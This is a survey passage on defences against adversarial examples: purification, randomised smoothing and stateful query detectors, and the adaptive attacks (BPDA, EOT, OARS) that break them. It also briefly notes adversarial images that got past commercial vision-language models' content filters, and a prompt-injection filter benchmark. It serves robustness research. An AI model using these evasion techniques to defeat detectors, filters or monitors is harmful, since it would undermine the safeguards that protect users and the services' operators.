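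The small search radius is much of the reason the detector's protection falls short of twice the classifier's budget. To extend protection from 8/255 to 16/255, the converse requires a search radius of 8/255, nearly six times as large. The leading CIFAR-10 model correctly labels 93.7% of clean images but only 73.7% under attack at 8/255, so a detector searching that widely would reject at least 20% of all clean images even though the model labels them correctly.

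## Defences that clean or randomise the input

Some inference-time defences try to classify an altered input correctly rather than just reject it, because a self-driving car that rejects an altered speed-limit sign still does not know the speed limit. They clean the input, add randomness or adjust the network to each image. Most fit in front of an existing classifier without retraining, so they are easy to try, but most have lost much of their reported accuracy against attacks designed to account for them.

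### Compression, smoothing and rounding

ART offers several ordinary image operations as defences, including JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and the smoothing and bit-depth reduction also used in feature squeezing. When they are used this way, the system returns the prediction for the cleaned image without comparing it with any others.

Guo and others tried JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and cropping on ImageNet classifiers, along with two methods of their own. One dropped random pixels and filled the gaps smoothly, and the other rebuilt the image from patches of clean images. The strongest of the five kept more than 60% accuracy in their tests.

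An attacker who knows the transformation can treat it as an extra first layer of the network, as Carlini and Wagner did with blurring. If g is the transformation and f the classifier, the attacker looks for a small change to the input x that makes f(g(x)) wrong. Rounding is harder to attack this way than blurring. Suppose the defence rounds every pixel to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Pixels at 0.40 and 0.42 both become 1/3, so raising a pixel from one to the other has no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero.

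Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, solved this with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real system forwards, rounding included, but treats the rounding as if it did nothing when working backwards:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

If the gradient at the rounded image shows that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attacker raises the original pixel by 0.02 and repeats. After six steps the pixel has risen from 0.40 to 0.52, and the rounded value that the classifier receives has jumped from 0.33 to 0.67. Rounding can therefore magnify a change, in this case from 0.12 to 0.33.

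The approximation works because g returns an image much like the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero against the strongest of Guo's defences and succeeded with every targeted attack, using the smallest perturbation budget that Guo had considered.

The attacker does not need to know the exact settings either. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked a vision-language model that answers questions about text in photographs, with ε = 8/255. One of their attacks survives JPEG compression at qualities from 60 to 95. When the defender compressed at quality 20, outside that range, the model's accuracy under the whole set of attacks was 70.6%. Adding an attack that covered qualities from 10 to 95 lowered it to 58.5%.

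### Seven defences out of nine

Zero gradients from rounding are a case of gradient masking, the effect behind defensive distillation's early success. To see how common it was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine came with claims of white-box robustness, and none had a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which arose in three ways:

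- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step such as rounding.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run because the defence is random.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** shrink to nothing or grow without limit because the defence runs a network many times in a row.

The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The two remaining defences were both forms of adversarial training, and their published figures held up.

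For random defences, the remedy is to average. Xie and others resized each image to a random size and placed it at a random position on a blank background. Their strongest attack used a small, fixed set of these patterns and left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues simply drew new random patterns at every step and averaged the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

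gradient of the average of f(t(x)) = average of the gradients of f(t(x))

Here t is one random transformation. If a pixel's gradient is +3, −2, +2 and +1 under four random resizings, the average is +1, so the attacker raises the pixel's value. Accuracy fell to zero at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times.

The same study covered the LID detector, which missed high-confidence adversarial examples even though the attacker had ignored it.

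Masking can also weaken a defence that would otherwise work. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. The encoding weakened the attacks used in training, so the network learned to resist only weak ones. In the original results, a transfer attack reduced accuracy to 67%, which was lower than under the white-box attack. This was a sign of masking, because a white-box attacker has more information.

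### Diffusion purification

Purification with a generative model goes further than compression, because it replaces the fine detail in an image instead of just removing it. The best-known version, DiffPure, comes from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. The defence has three steps:

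1. **Add noise.** Replace the image x with √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, where z is random Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows.
2. **Remove it.** Run the diffusion model from that noise level back to zero, in many small steps that each add some fresh randomness.
3. **Classify** the result with the ordinary classifier.

On CIFAR-10, with the usual 100 noise steps, α is about 0.90. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while an attack at 8/255 changes each pixel by at most 0.06. The noise drowns out the attack but leaves the larger shapes visible, and the diffusion model fills in detail typical of clean images. The noise must be strong enough to remove the attack without erasing the object.

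Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the defence adds more noise. Because this result is about distributions, it does not limit what an attacker can do to a particular image. They also proved an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original, but the bound is lowest when the defence adds no noise, so it does not show that purification helps.

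DiffPure looked very effective in its experiments, reaching 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached between 41% and 44%, depending on the classifier. These figures came from AutoAttack, with each gradient averaged over 20 random runs.

Computing the gradient through the whole denoising process normally requires storing every step, which takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues reconstructed it by solving a second equation numerically. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that errors in the numerical solution made the attack weaker. They instead attacked using ordinary gradients computed through a shortened version of the denoising process, which needed less memory. DiffPure's accuracy under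 PGD with averaging fell from 74.38% to 46.84%. AutoAttack was less effective even with the better gradients, leaving accuracy at 63.60%. Another diffusion purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) computed the full gradient by recalculating intermediate steps instead of storing them. With 200 PGD steps and 20 random runs per step, they measured 45.83% robust accuracy for a version of DiffPure that had originally scored 71.29%. Doubling the number of steps or runs made no real difference, which suggests that this kind of attack can't lower the score much further. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the 45.83% figure when describing how far the estimates have fallen.

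In the original paper, Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of only 39.86% when they denoised without fresh randomness, 31 points lower than with it. In a similar comparison using a stronger attack, Li and colleagues found 41.21% without the randomness and 45.83% with it. Most of the apparent benefit of randomness had therefore come from interfering with the attack.

DiffPure's robust accuracy of about 46% is roughly level with that of Mądry's 2017 network and far below the current CIFAR-10 record of 73.71%. It does, however, resist unfamiliar kinds of attack better than adversarial training, which mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. In Nie's tests, a network trained against L∞ attacks kept only 4.8% accuracy when the attacker bent the image slightly instead of changing pixel values, while DiffPure kept 55.0%. DiffPure's figure is probably too high, since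 it predates the better attacks. But Li and colleagues used their stronger evaluation on ADBM, a diffusion model they had retrained for purification, and still found it much more robust than adversarial training to unfamiliar attacks. On CIFAR-10, ADBM's robust accuracy averaged 4.4 points higher than DiffPure's.

BPDA is effective against JPEG, but testing a diffusion purifier only with BPDA badly overestimates its robustness. DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy under this attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes the difference to how much each defence changes clean images. JPEG and blurring hardly change them, so treating the defence as if it did nothing is a fair approximation. A diffusion purifier changes even clean images substantially, so the approximate gradient points in the wrong direction.

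A proper test takes a lot of compute. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a small purifier with only nine denoising steps, starting from 64 correctly classified images. After 100 PGD steps, accuracy was 14.1%, and the experiment took two days on two high-end GPUs. Another attempt, which trained a network to imitate a purifier and supply its gradients, used about 2,000 GPU hours.

Newer attacks drop the pixel limit. DiffBreak, by Kassis and others, makes smooth changes across broad areas of the image and uses a measure of visual similarity to keep them hard to notice. Such changes resemble natural variation, so a denoiser tends not to remove them. In the tests in *TARO* (2026), DiffBreak reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This result is not comparable with the 45.83%, because the attacker could change pixels by more than 8/255. The paper's own purifier held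 up substantially better, but its designers ran the test themselves, on only 64 images.

### Purifiers in front of an AI agent

Attacks on images now matter outside laboratory classifiers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on public image models and sent the resulting images to six commercial vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their attempts to disguise a person's identity or get past a content filter succeeded 22% to 100% of the time, without access to the commercial models' parameters.

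Lin and colleagues tested whether purifiers protect a web shopping agent. The agent looks at a page with five products and picks the one the user asked for. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change that leaves the product recognisable. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly on 60 pages.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker who knows the defence |
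|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The diffusion purifiers are clearly better than JPEG, and the 80.8% is impressive for such a large budget. That figure is likely to fall, though, because the informed attack used only 60 steps with two random runs per step, while Li and colleagues needed 200 steps with 20 runs each for DiffPure. Lin and colleagues treat their figures for informed attacks as upper limits.

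Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use, but purification has become much faster. The purifiers in the table need only a few denoising steps and take about a second per run on a shopping page, compared with 46 seconds for the original 200-step version. But the agent averages four runs per decision, and reading text in photographs took 20 runs of 1.4 seconds each. Shrinking images to the diffusion model's usual 256 × 256 pixels would save time, but it lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 35.7 points because small text became unreadable.

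### Defences that adapt to each input

Other defences run an optimisation for every input, adjusting either the image or the network to improve some score. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of them on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. The perturbation budget was 8/255, except for Chen's defence, which was tested at 2/255. Computation is measured relative to the same network without the defence.

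| Defence | What it does for each input | Reported accuracy | Accuracy found | Network alone | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and others | Passes features through a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Wu and others | Attacks the image again | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Hwang and others | Lowers a detector's score | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao and others | Restores patterns typical of clean images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
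| Alfarra and others | Raises confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Qian and others | Corrects the image in one learned step | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Chen and others | Corrects activations in each layer | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Shi and others | Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Yoon and others | Adds noise, then denoises | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

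Training had already made five of the networks robust. The added defence made four of them worse and left the fifth unchanged. Only Yoon's denoiser gave a substantial gain, and it started from a network with no robustness. Lee and Kim later measured 33.48% for the same defence, which is good support for the lower figure.

Croce and colleagues point out that Alfarra's method could never have worked, because it takes the classifier's first answer and changes the image to make the classifier more confident in it, so a wrong answer stays wrong. The reported gain of more than 12 points arose because the method made the classifier almost completely confident everywhere, which flattened the loss and stopped gradient attacks from working. An attack that used only the predicted labels gave the same 66.6% with and without the defence.

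Hwang's method cleans each image by altering it until a detector rates it as normal, but the network then does 5.5 points worse under attack than with no defence.

AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a network, and this default explains some of the inflated reports. Kang and Mao both attacked the robust network alone and passed the results to the defended version, so many of their "attacked" images were clean. For Kang's defence, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy when they copied this procedure and 52.2% when they also passed on the altered images from failed attacks.

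### Attacking the input a second time

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, January 2026) proposes a way to recover the correct label after a detector has flagged an image. Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image just across a class boundary. The method attacks the flagged image again, lowering the classifier's confidence in its current answer until the label changes a second time. If the first attack moved the image just across the boundary from "cat" to "dog", the second will probably move it back to "cat", because that boundary is the closest.

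This defence recovered the right label for more than 90% of images under untargeted attacks, in every combination of seven attacks and three image datasets. It recovered only 12% to 39% under targeted FGSM attacks aimed at the classifier's third, fourth or fifth choice. FGSM takes one large step, so the image can land far from its original class, with other classes in between. For example, a cat image pushed far into the "dog" class may end up closer to "fox" than to "cat", and the second attack then returns "fox".

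The method depends on the detector that runs before it. It changes each flagged image until the label changes, so a correctly classified clean image gets a wrong label if the detector flags it by mistake. In the tests, the detector wrongly flagged between 4% and 17% of clean images, depending on its settings and the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the setting that wrongly flagged the fewest clean images missed more than a fifth of the attacks.

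Morimoto and colleagues did not test their defence against an attacker who knew about the second attack. Such an attacker could aim for a point whose nearest boundary leads to another wrong class, or use a high-confidence attack to push the image far past the boundary. Wu's defence, in the table above, is an earlier version of the idea that works without a detector, but it slightly weakened the network.

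### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it comes with a proof that holds against every attack within a stated distance. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), proved that no change with an L2 length below

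R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter that label. Here p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label, which must be above one half, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16.

The formula comes from the case where the boundary between the top class and everything else is flat. If 99% of noisy copies fall on the right side, the input must be 2.326 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 1.16. If an attacker moves the input 0.5 straight towards the boundary, it is 1.326 standard deviations away, and about 91% of copies still get the right label. If the attacker moves it 1.16, the share falls to 50% and the label can change. Real boundaries are curved, but the proof shows that no shape with the same p makes the share fall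 faster than a flat one.

The proof holds for any classifier, so the attacker may know everything about it except the random draws. The defender can also put a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise, as in research that Li and colleagues mention. This uses much the same components as DiffPure, but the guarantee comes from classifying many noisy copies and measuring how strongly the predicted labels agree.

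That takes a lot of computation, which Li and colleagues see as a serious obstacle to practical use. The defender cannot know p exactly and has to estimate a safe lower limit from a sample. Suppose that σ is 0.5, the defender accepts a 0.1% risk of overestimating p, and every copy gets the same label. The defender can then certify a radius of about 1.23 with 1,000 copies. Using 100,000 copies increases the radius by only about 55%, to about 1.91.

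More noise does not necessarily help either. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. Doubling σ to 0.5 increases the radius only if p stays above about 0.88, and noise with a standard deviation of half the pixel range makes many images hard to classify. The certificate guarantees only that the label will not change within that radius, so a clean image that the model misclassifies can receive one too.

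The guarantee is for L2 distance, and it is much smaller when converted to a limit on the change to each pixel value (L∞). Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 5/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.16. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, so the same L2 radius covers L∞ changes of only up to 0.8/255, less than one brightness level.

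## Detecting an attack from a series of queries

A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every input sent to it. An attacker with only black-box access has to build an adversarial example by trial and error on those servers, usually by sending thousands of slightly different versions of one image. Stateful detection looks for such a series by comparing each new query with stored ones. It can therefore detect an attack even if each query looks harmless, without having to decide whether a particular image is adversarial. It is useless against a white-box attacker, who searches on their own computer and sends only the finished image.

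Attackers cannot easily avoid sending similar queries. They have to probe close to the current image to estimate a gradient, and the final image has to lie close to the original. For *Blacklight* (2022), Li, Shan and colleagues ran eight query-based attacks on an ImageNet classifier. On average, consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than two photographs picked at random.

### Comparing a query with earlier ones

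The service reduces each query to a fingerprint, a short list of numbers that stays nearly the same when the image changes slightly. It then looks up the most similar stored fingerprints and flags the query if enough of them are close.

For example, suppose the service flags a query when its average distance to the three nearest stored queries is below 1.5. An attacker sends a picture of a dog, followed by slightly altered copies:

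| Query | Distances to the three nearest stored queries | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dog | 4.0, 4.6, 5.2 | 4.6 | Accepted |
| First altered copy | 0.2, 4.1, 4.7 | 3.0 | Accepted |
| Second altered copy | 0.2, 0.3, 4.2 | 1.6 | Accepted |
| Third altered copy | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | Flagged |

Counting three neighbours keeps one accidental near-duplicate from setting off an alarm, but it also gives the attacker three answers before the first detection.

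### The first detector, and the problem of accounts

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. It keeps a separate history for each account and compares each new query with its 50 nearest neighbours in that history. A neural network called the similarity encoder turns each image into a fingerprint of 256 numbers. They trained the encoder to give similar fingerprints to an image and its rotated, shifted or brightened copies. They set the detection threshold to flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. After a detection, the service bans the account and clears its history.

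They measured the defence by the number of detections before an attack succeeded, since the attacker loses an account with each one. Their test attacks used only the predicted label and aimed for a chosen wrong class. The Boundary Attack, which starts from an image of the target class and moves towards the original while keeping the wrong label, needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. NES, the random-probing attack by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks were detected once every 51 queries, the fastest possible rate with 50 neighbours.

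Chen and his co-authors also designed an adaptive attack, query blinding, which disguises each query in a way that should not change the model's answer, such as by brightening the image. The best version they found used a trained autoencoder and succeeded 76% of the time, but was detected an average of 97 times. It would have been detected only 12 times if the defence had used plain L2 distance instead of its own encoder to compare queries.

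If the service kept each user's last 10,000 queries, avoiding detection with a single account would cost an estimated $1,500 or so per adversarial image, compared with about $20 without the defence. The attacker would have to send 10,000 random images before each of the 97 detections to push earlier queries out of the history, at $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

Opening more accounts is much cheaper. Li and colleagues point out that the detector rejects fewer than 2% of an attack's queries, so the attacker can continue from a new account after each ban. Attacks have also become faster. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) needed only two or three accounts for the quickest untargeted attacks and about 20 for targeted ones.

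### Blacklight

Blacklight keeps one store for all accounts and rejects suspicious queries without banning anyone. It builds a fingerprint in four steps:

1. Add a secret random pattern to the image and round each pixel value down to a coarse scale, in steps of 50 on the range from 0 to 255.
2. Write all the values in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it, one place at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 windows.
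3. Turn each window into a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same contents.
4. Sort the hashes and keep the top 50.

Blacklight flags a query if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of any one earlier query.

The rounding hides small changes. Without the secret pattern, the values 60, 130, 210 and 90 become 1, 2, 4 and 1. If an attacker changes them to 57, 133, 206 and 94, the rounded values stay the same, and so does the hash. Changing 210 to 198 alters the rounded value, but a single value appears in at most 20 of the 3,053 windows.

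Li and colleagues tested the eight attacks on four image datasets. Blacklight detected all of them, the Boundary Attack after 18 to 42 queries and the other seven within 8 on average. It flagged at least 96% of the queries in those seven attacks. When it rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false positive rate on the test images was below 0.1%.

The service also has to empty the store periodically, for instance once a day. An attacker could stop after each rejection and resume after the next reset. The first version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that the fastest attack would need 1,092 resets on average, or about three years with daily resets.

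### An attack that learns from rejections

Feng and colleagues evaded Blacklight and three similar detectors with a method called OARS (oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling). The attacker learns from accepted and rejected queries how different queries must be to avoid rejection, then adjusts an existing attack to keep them that far apart. The attacker does not need to know which detector the service uses.

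The table shows how six attacks performed against Blacklight, each tested on 100 images per dataset. None succeeded in their standard form, and with query blinding, only Square Attack succeeded on more than 1% of images. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | Model output used | Goal | CIFAR-10 success | Queries | ImageNet success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
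| NES | Scores | Targeted | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack | Scores | Untargeted | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Targeted | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | Label | Targeted | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 |
| SurFree | Label | Untargeted | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | Untargeted | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

Blacklight made attacks only slightly more expensive. NES needs about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 model and about 1,540 against one defended by Blacklight. The extra queries cost less than a dollar at commercial prices. The largest increase in cost, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, was about $18.

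Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by loosening its definition of "similar" so that it would flag more queries. Every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) shows that this trade-off between detection and false positives extends beyond Blacklight, and derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of fingerprints.

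A service could hide its rejections by returning random labels, but then someone who sent the same clean photograph twice might get a wrong label the second time. An attacker could therefore cause an error without altering the image.

### Adding a test for trends

In June 2026, Lee, Fang and Chang responded with a two-phase detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. The first phase looks for similar queries, much as Blacklight does, but rounds pixel values more coarsely and partly at random. It therefore catches queries that are further apart, but also raises more false alarms.

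The second phase is meant to remove the false alarms. Over a series of at least 15 similar queries, it tracks the probability the model assigns to the class it predicted for the first query. During an attack this probability tends to drift, for example from 0.90 to 0.86, 0.81 and 0.77, because each query builds on the last. For similar but harmless images it should go up and down without a pattern. The detector applies the Ljung-Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.025.

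On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the detector flagged all 100 ordinary attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones, which included stills from a fixed camera. With its default settings, Blacklight also caught every attack, but it flagged nearly all the camera sequences too.

The evidence on OARS is much weaker. Lee and colleagues report that OARS can now succeed only by adding substantial noise, which would defeat the purpose of an adversarial example. In their tests, OARS versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack never succeeded within 50,000 queries. By OARS's estimate, its queries needed about twice as much noise to be accepted as they did against Blacklight. That figure describes the attacker's probing queries, not a finished adversarial image. The results table lists no successes, so it doesn't show how noisy a successful image would be.

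On CIFAR-10, the same two attacks also failed every time against Blacklight, although Feng and colleagues had succeeded with them 82% and 98% of the time. Since the attacks failed even against a detector known to be breakable, their failure against the new one is weak evidence that it works. The ImageNet test is more informative, because the attacks beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of images and the new detector on none. But the test used only 20 images, and zero successes in 20 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack were also among the least successful OARS attacks on ImageNet in Feng's study. Lee and colleagues did not try the OARS versions of NES or SurFree, which had succeeded on 100% and 93% of images.

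They also tested OARS against the first phase alone. The complete detector raises an alarm only when both phases agree, so it is at least as easy to evade as the first phase. An attacker who knew about the second phase could try to disguise the trend, but nobody seems to have tested this. Waiting for 15 similar queries is also a weakness, because an attack can succeed sooner. In Feng's tests, Square Attack with query blinding fooled a CIFAR-10 model behind Blacklight on 33% of images, after an average of two queries.

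The new detector probably makes some attacks harder, and it handles camera images far better than Blacklight, but its resistance to OARS is unproven.

### Returning misleading scores

Some defences answer every query but make the answers less useful to the attacker. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes one that adds random noise to each input before classifying it. The noise obscures the small differences the attacker is trying to measure, but it also changes some predictions for clean images.

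*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, 2022) describes AAA, a defence that alters the model's scores after classification without changing the predicted label. The altered scores make changes that help the attack appear to hurt it. Under Square Attack, a CIFAR-10 network with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy, compared with 67.44% for adversarial training. But an attacker who notices that progress has stalled can start looking for changes that appear to hurt the attack.

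Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tried to block both directions. Their method, published in February 2026, changes the margin, the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up. The attack succeeds when the true margin L falls below zero. The defence divides the range of margins into intervals of width τ, and each interval into narrow bands that alternate between two formulas. If the interval starts at b, the reported margin is one of these:

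rising band: b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

falling band: b + hτ − h(L − b)

In a rising band the reported margin moves with the true one, and in a falling band it moves the opposite way. With the paper's settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, an attacker in the interval from 0 to 6 might see this:

| True margin | Band | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Rising | 3.90 |
| 2.8 | Falling | 0.96 |
| 2.5 | Rising | 3.55 |
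| 1.9 | Falling | 1.23 |

The step from 3.0 to 2.8 looks like a big improvement, so the attacker accepts it. Every further improvement within the interval then looks worse than 0.96, so an ordinary attack gets stuck.

Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet pictures against Square Attack, limited to 2,500 queries. They used the standard attack and three adaptive versions. The table shows the accuracy of one network, a WideResNet.

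| Defence | Standard attack | Most damaging of the four versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random noise (stronger setting) | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear version | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine version | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The 60.9% comes from an attack that sometimes accepts an apparently worse image to escape such traps. The same attack left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, so the attack was weak to begin with and the defence made little difference. A better attack of this type could do considerably more damage.

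A more basic problem with the formulas is that anyone who knows τ and h can tell which band a score came from, although Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker cannot. A score above b + hτ always comes from a rising band, and any other score comes from a falling one. In the example the dividing line is 1.8, so a reported 0.96 must come from a falling band, and the true margin is (1.8 − 0.96)/0.3 = 2.8. An attacker could undo the defence this way for every query, which would probably bring accuracy back down to about the undefended 1.6%. The protection therefore depends on keeping τ and h secret, and none of the adaptive attacks in the paper tested that.

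Altered scores also do nothing against attacks that use only the label, such as HopSkipJump and SurFree, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

### What a query history misses

A transfer attack leaves no series of queries to detect, because the attacker does all the searching on another model and may send the target only one image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner say their method cannot catch such attacks. They suggest combining it with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples made for several other models. In their CIFAR-10 test, this training cut the success rate of transferred FGSM images from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

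A query history also offers no protection against an attacker who will accept any mistake on any image. A classifier that is 92% accurate gets about one clean image in 13 wrong, so the attacker can send different photographs until one is misclassified.

Ordinary users send similar inputs too, such as consecutive video frames or several shots of the same object. Li and colleagues ran Blacklight on Flickr photographs, 80,000 for each of 20 subjects, and measured false positive rates from 0.03% for flies to 1.01% for snails. These rates exclude duplicates, which made up as much as 4% of the pictures of one subject. False matches are more likely with a shared store than with separate histories, because one customer's photograph can cause the service to reject another's.

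Most services can store Blacklight's fingerprints without difficulty. Each takes 1,600 bytes, so a million queries fit in 2 GB. A platform that checks 300 million images a day, the figure Li and colleagues give for Facebook, would need about 480 GB to store each day's fingerprints.

Storing fingerprints protects privacy better than storing images, but anyone who obtains Blacklight's store and its secret values could still check whether a particular picture had been sent to the service. Deleting the history more often reduces that risk, but also lets an attacker who pauses after each rejection resume sooner.

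## How to judge a reported detection rate

Many of the detection rates described so far were accurate but came from easy tests. Readers of a new paper or product page therefore need to check what the rate measures and how hard the attacker tried.

### Two detectors with the same accuracy

Suppose a laboratory tests two detectors on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 attacked ones. Each detector gives only a high or a low score, and flags an image when the score is high. Detector A flags 900 of the attacked images and 100 of the clean ones. Detector B flags 810 attacked images and 10 clean ones. Both classify 1,800 of the 2,000 images correctly, an accuracy of 90%. Their AUCs are also 90%, if a tie between a clean and an attacked image counts as half a correct ranking.

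Now put each detector on a service that receives 100,000 images a day, 100 of them attacks:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and AUC in the laboratory | 90% | 90% |
| Attacks flagged per day | 90 | 81 |
| Clean images flagged per day | 9,990 | 999 |
| True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | 9% | 81% |

B misses nine more attacks a day than A but raises almost 9,000 fewer false alarms. An operator who could tolerate a false positive rate of only 1% would have to ignore nine in ten of A's alarms, chosen at random, and would catch 9% of the attacks.

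Accuracy doesn't show the difference because half of the laboratory's images were attacks, so the false positive rate and the rate of missed attacks counted equally. The AUC doesn't show it because it covers every possible threshold, including ones that would reject half of all clean images. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate describes a setting that someone might use, although 999 false alarms for 81 attacks may still be too many. For defences that reject inputs, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends publishing the whole ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, so that readers can look up the false positive rate they can tolerate.

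Measuring a low false positive rate requires many clean images. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 clean images, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate depends on a single image. Testing on few attacks causes the same problem. Lin and colleagues tested their shopping agent on 60 pages, and their interval for the 40.0% accuracy with JPEG compression runs from 28.3% to 51.7%.

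Some reports give only the share of attacks that succeed, which can be misleading without the rate of false alarms. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. On one benchmark, a filter called ProtectAI held the success rate of standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini to 8.2%, but the agent completed only 1.7% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 46.7% without it.

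Reporting a separate rate for each attack can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose three attacks each evade it on 20% of images, and never on the same ones. A paper can truthfully report 80% detection against every attack, yet an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 60% of images. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for results per image, counting an image as safe only if every attack on it failed. The difference can be large in practice. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them alone.

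### What the attacker knew

A system that fails on one input in a billion has just under a 0.1% chance of failing even one of a million random tests, but an attacker searches for the failing input deliberately. A robustness claim therefore means that nobody can find such an input, and the only experimental evidence for it is that someone competent tried hard to find one and failed.

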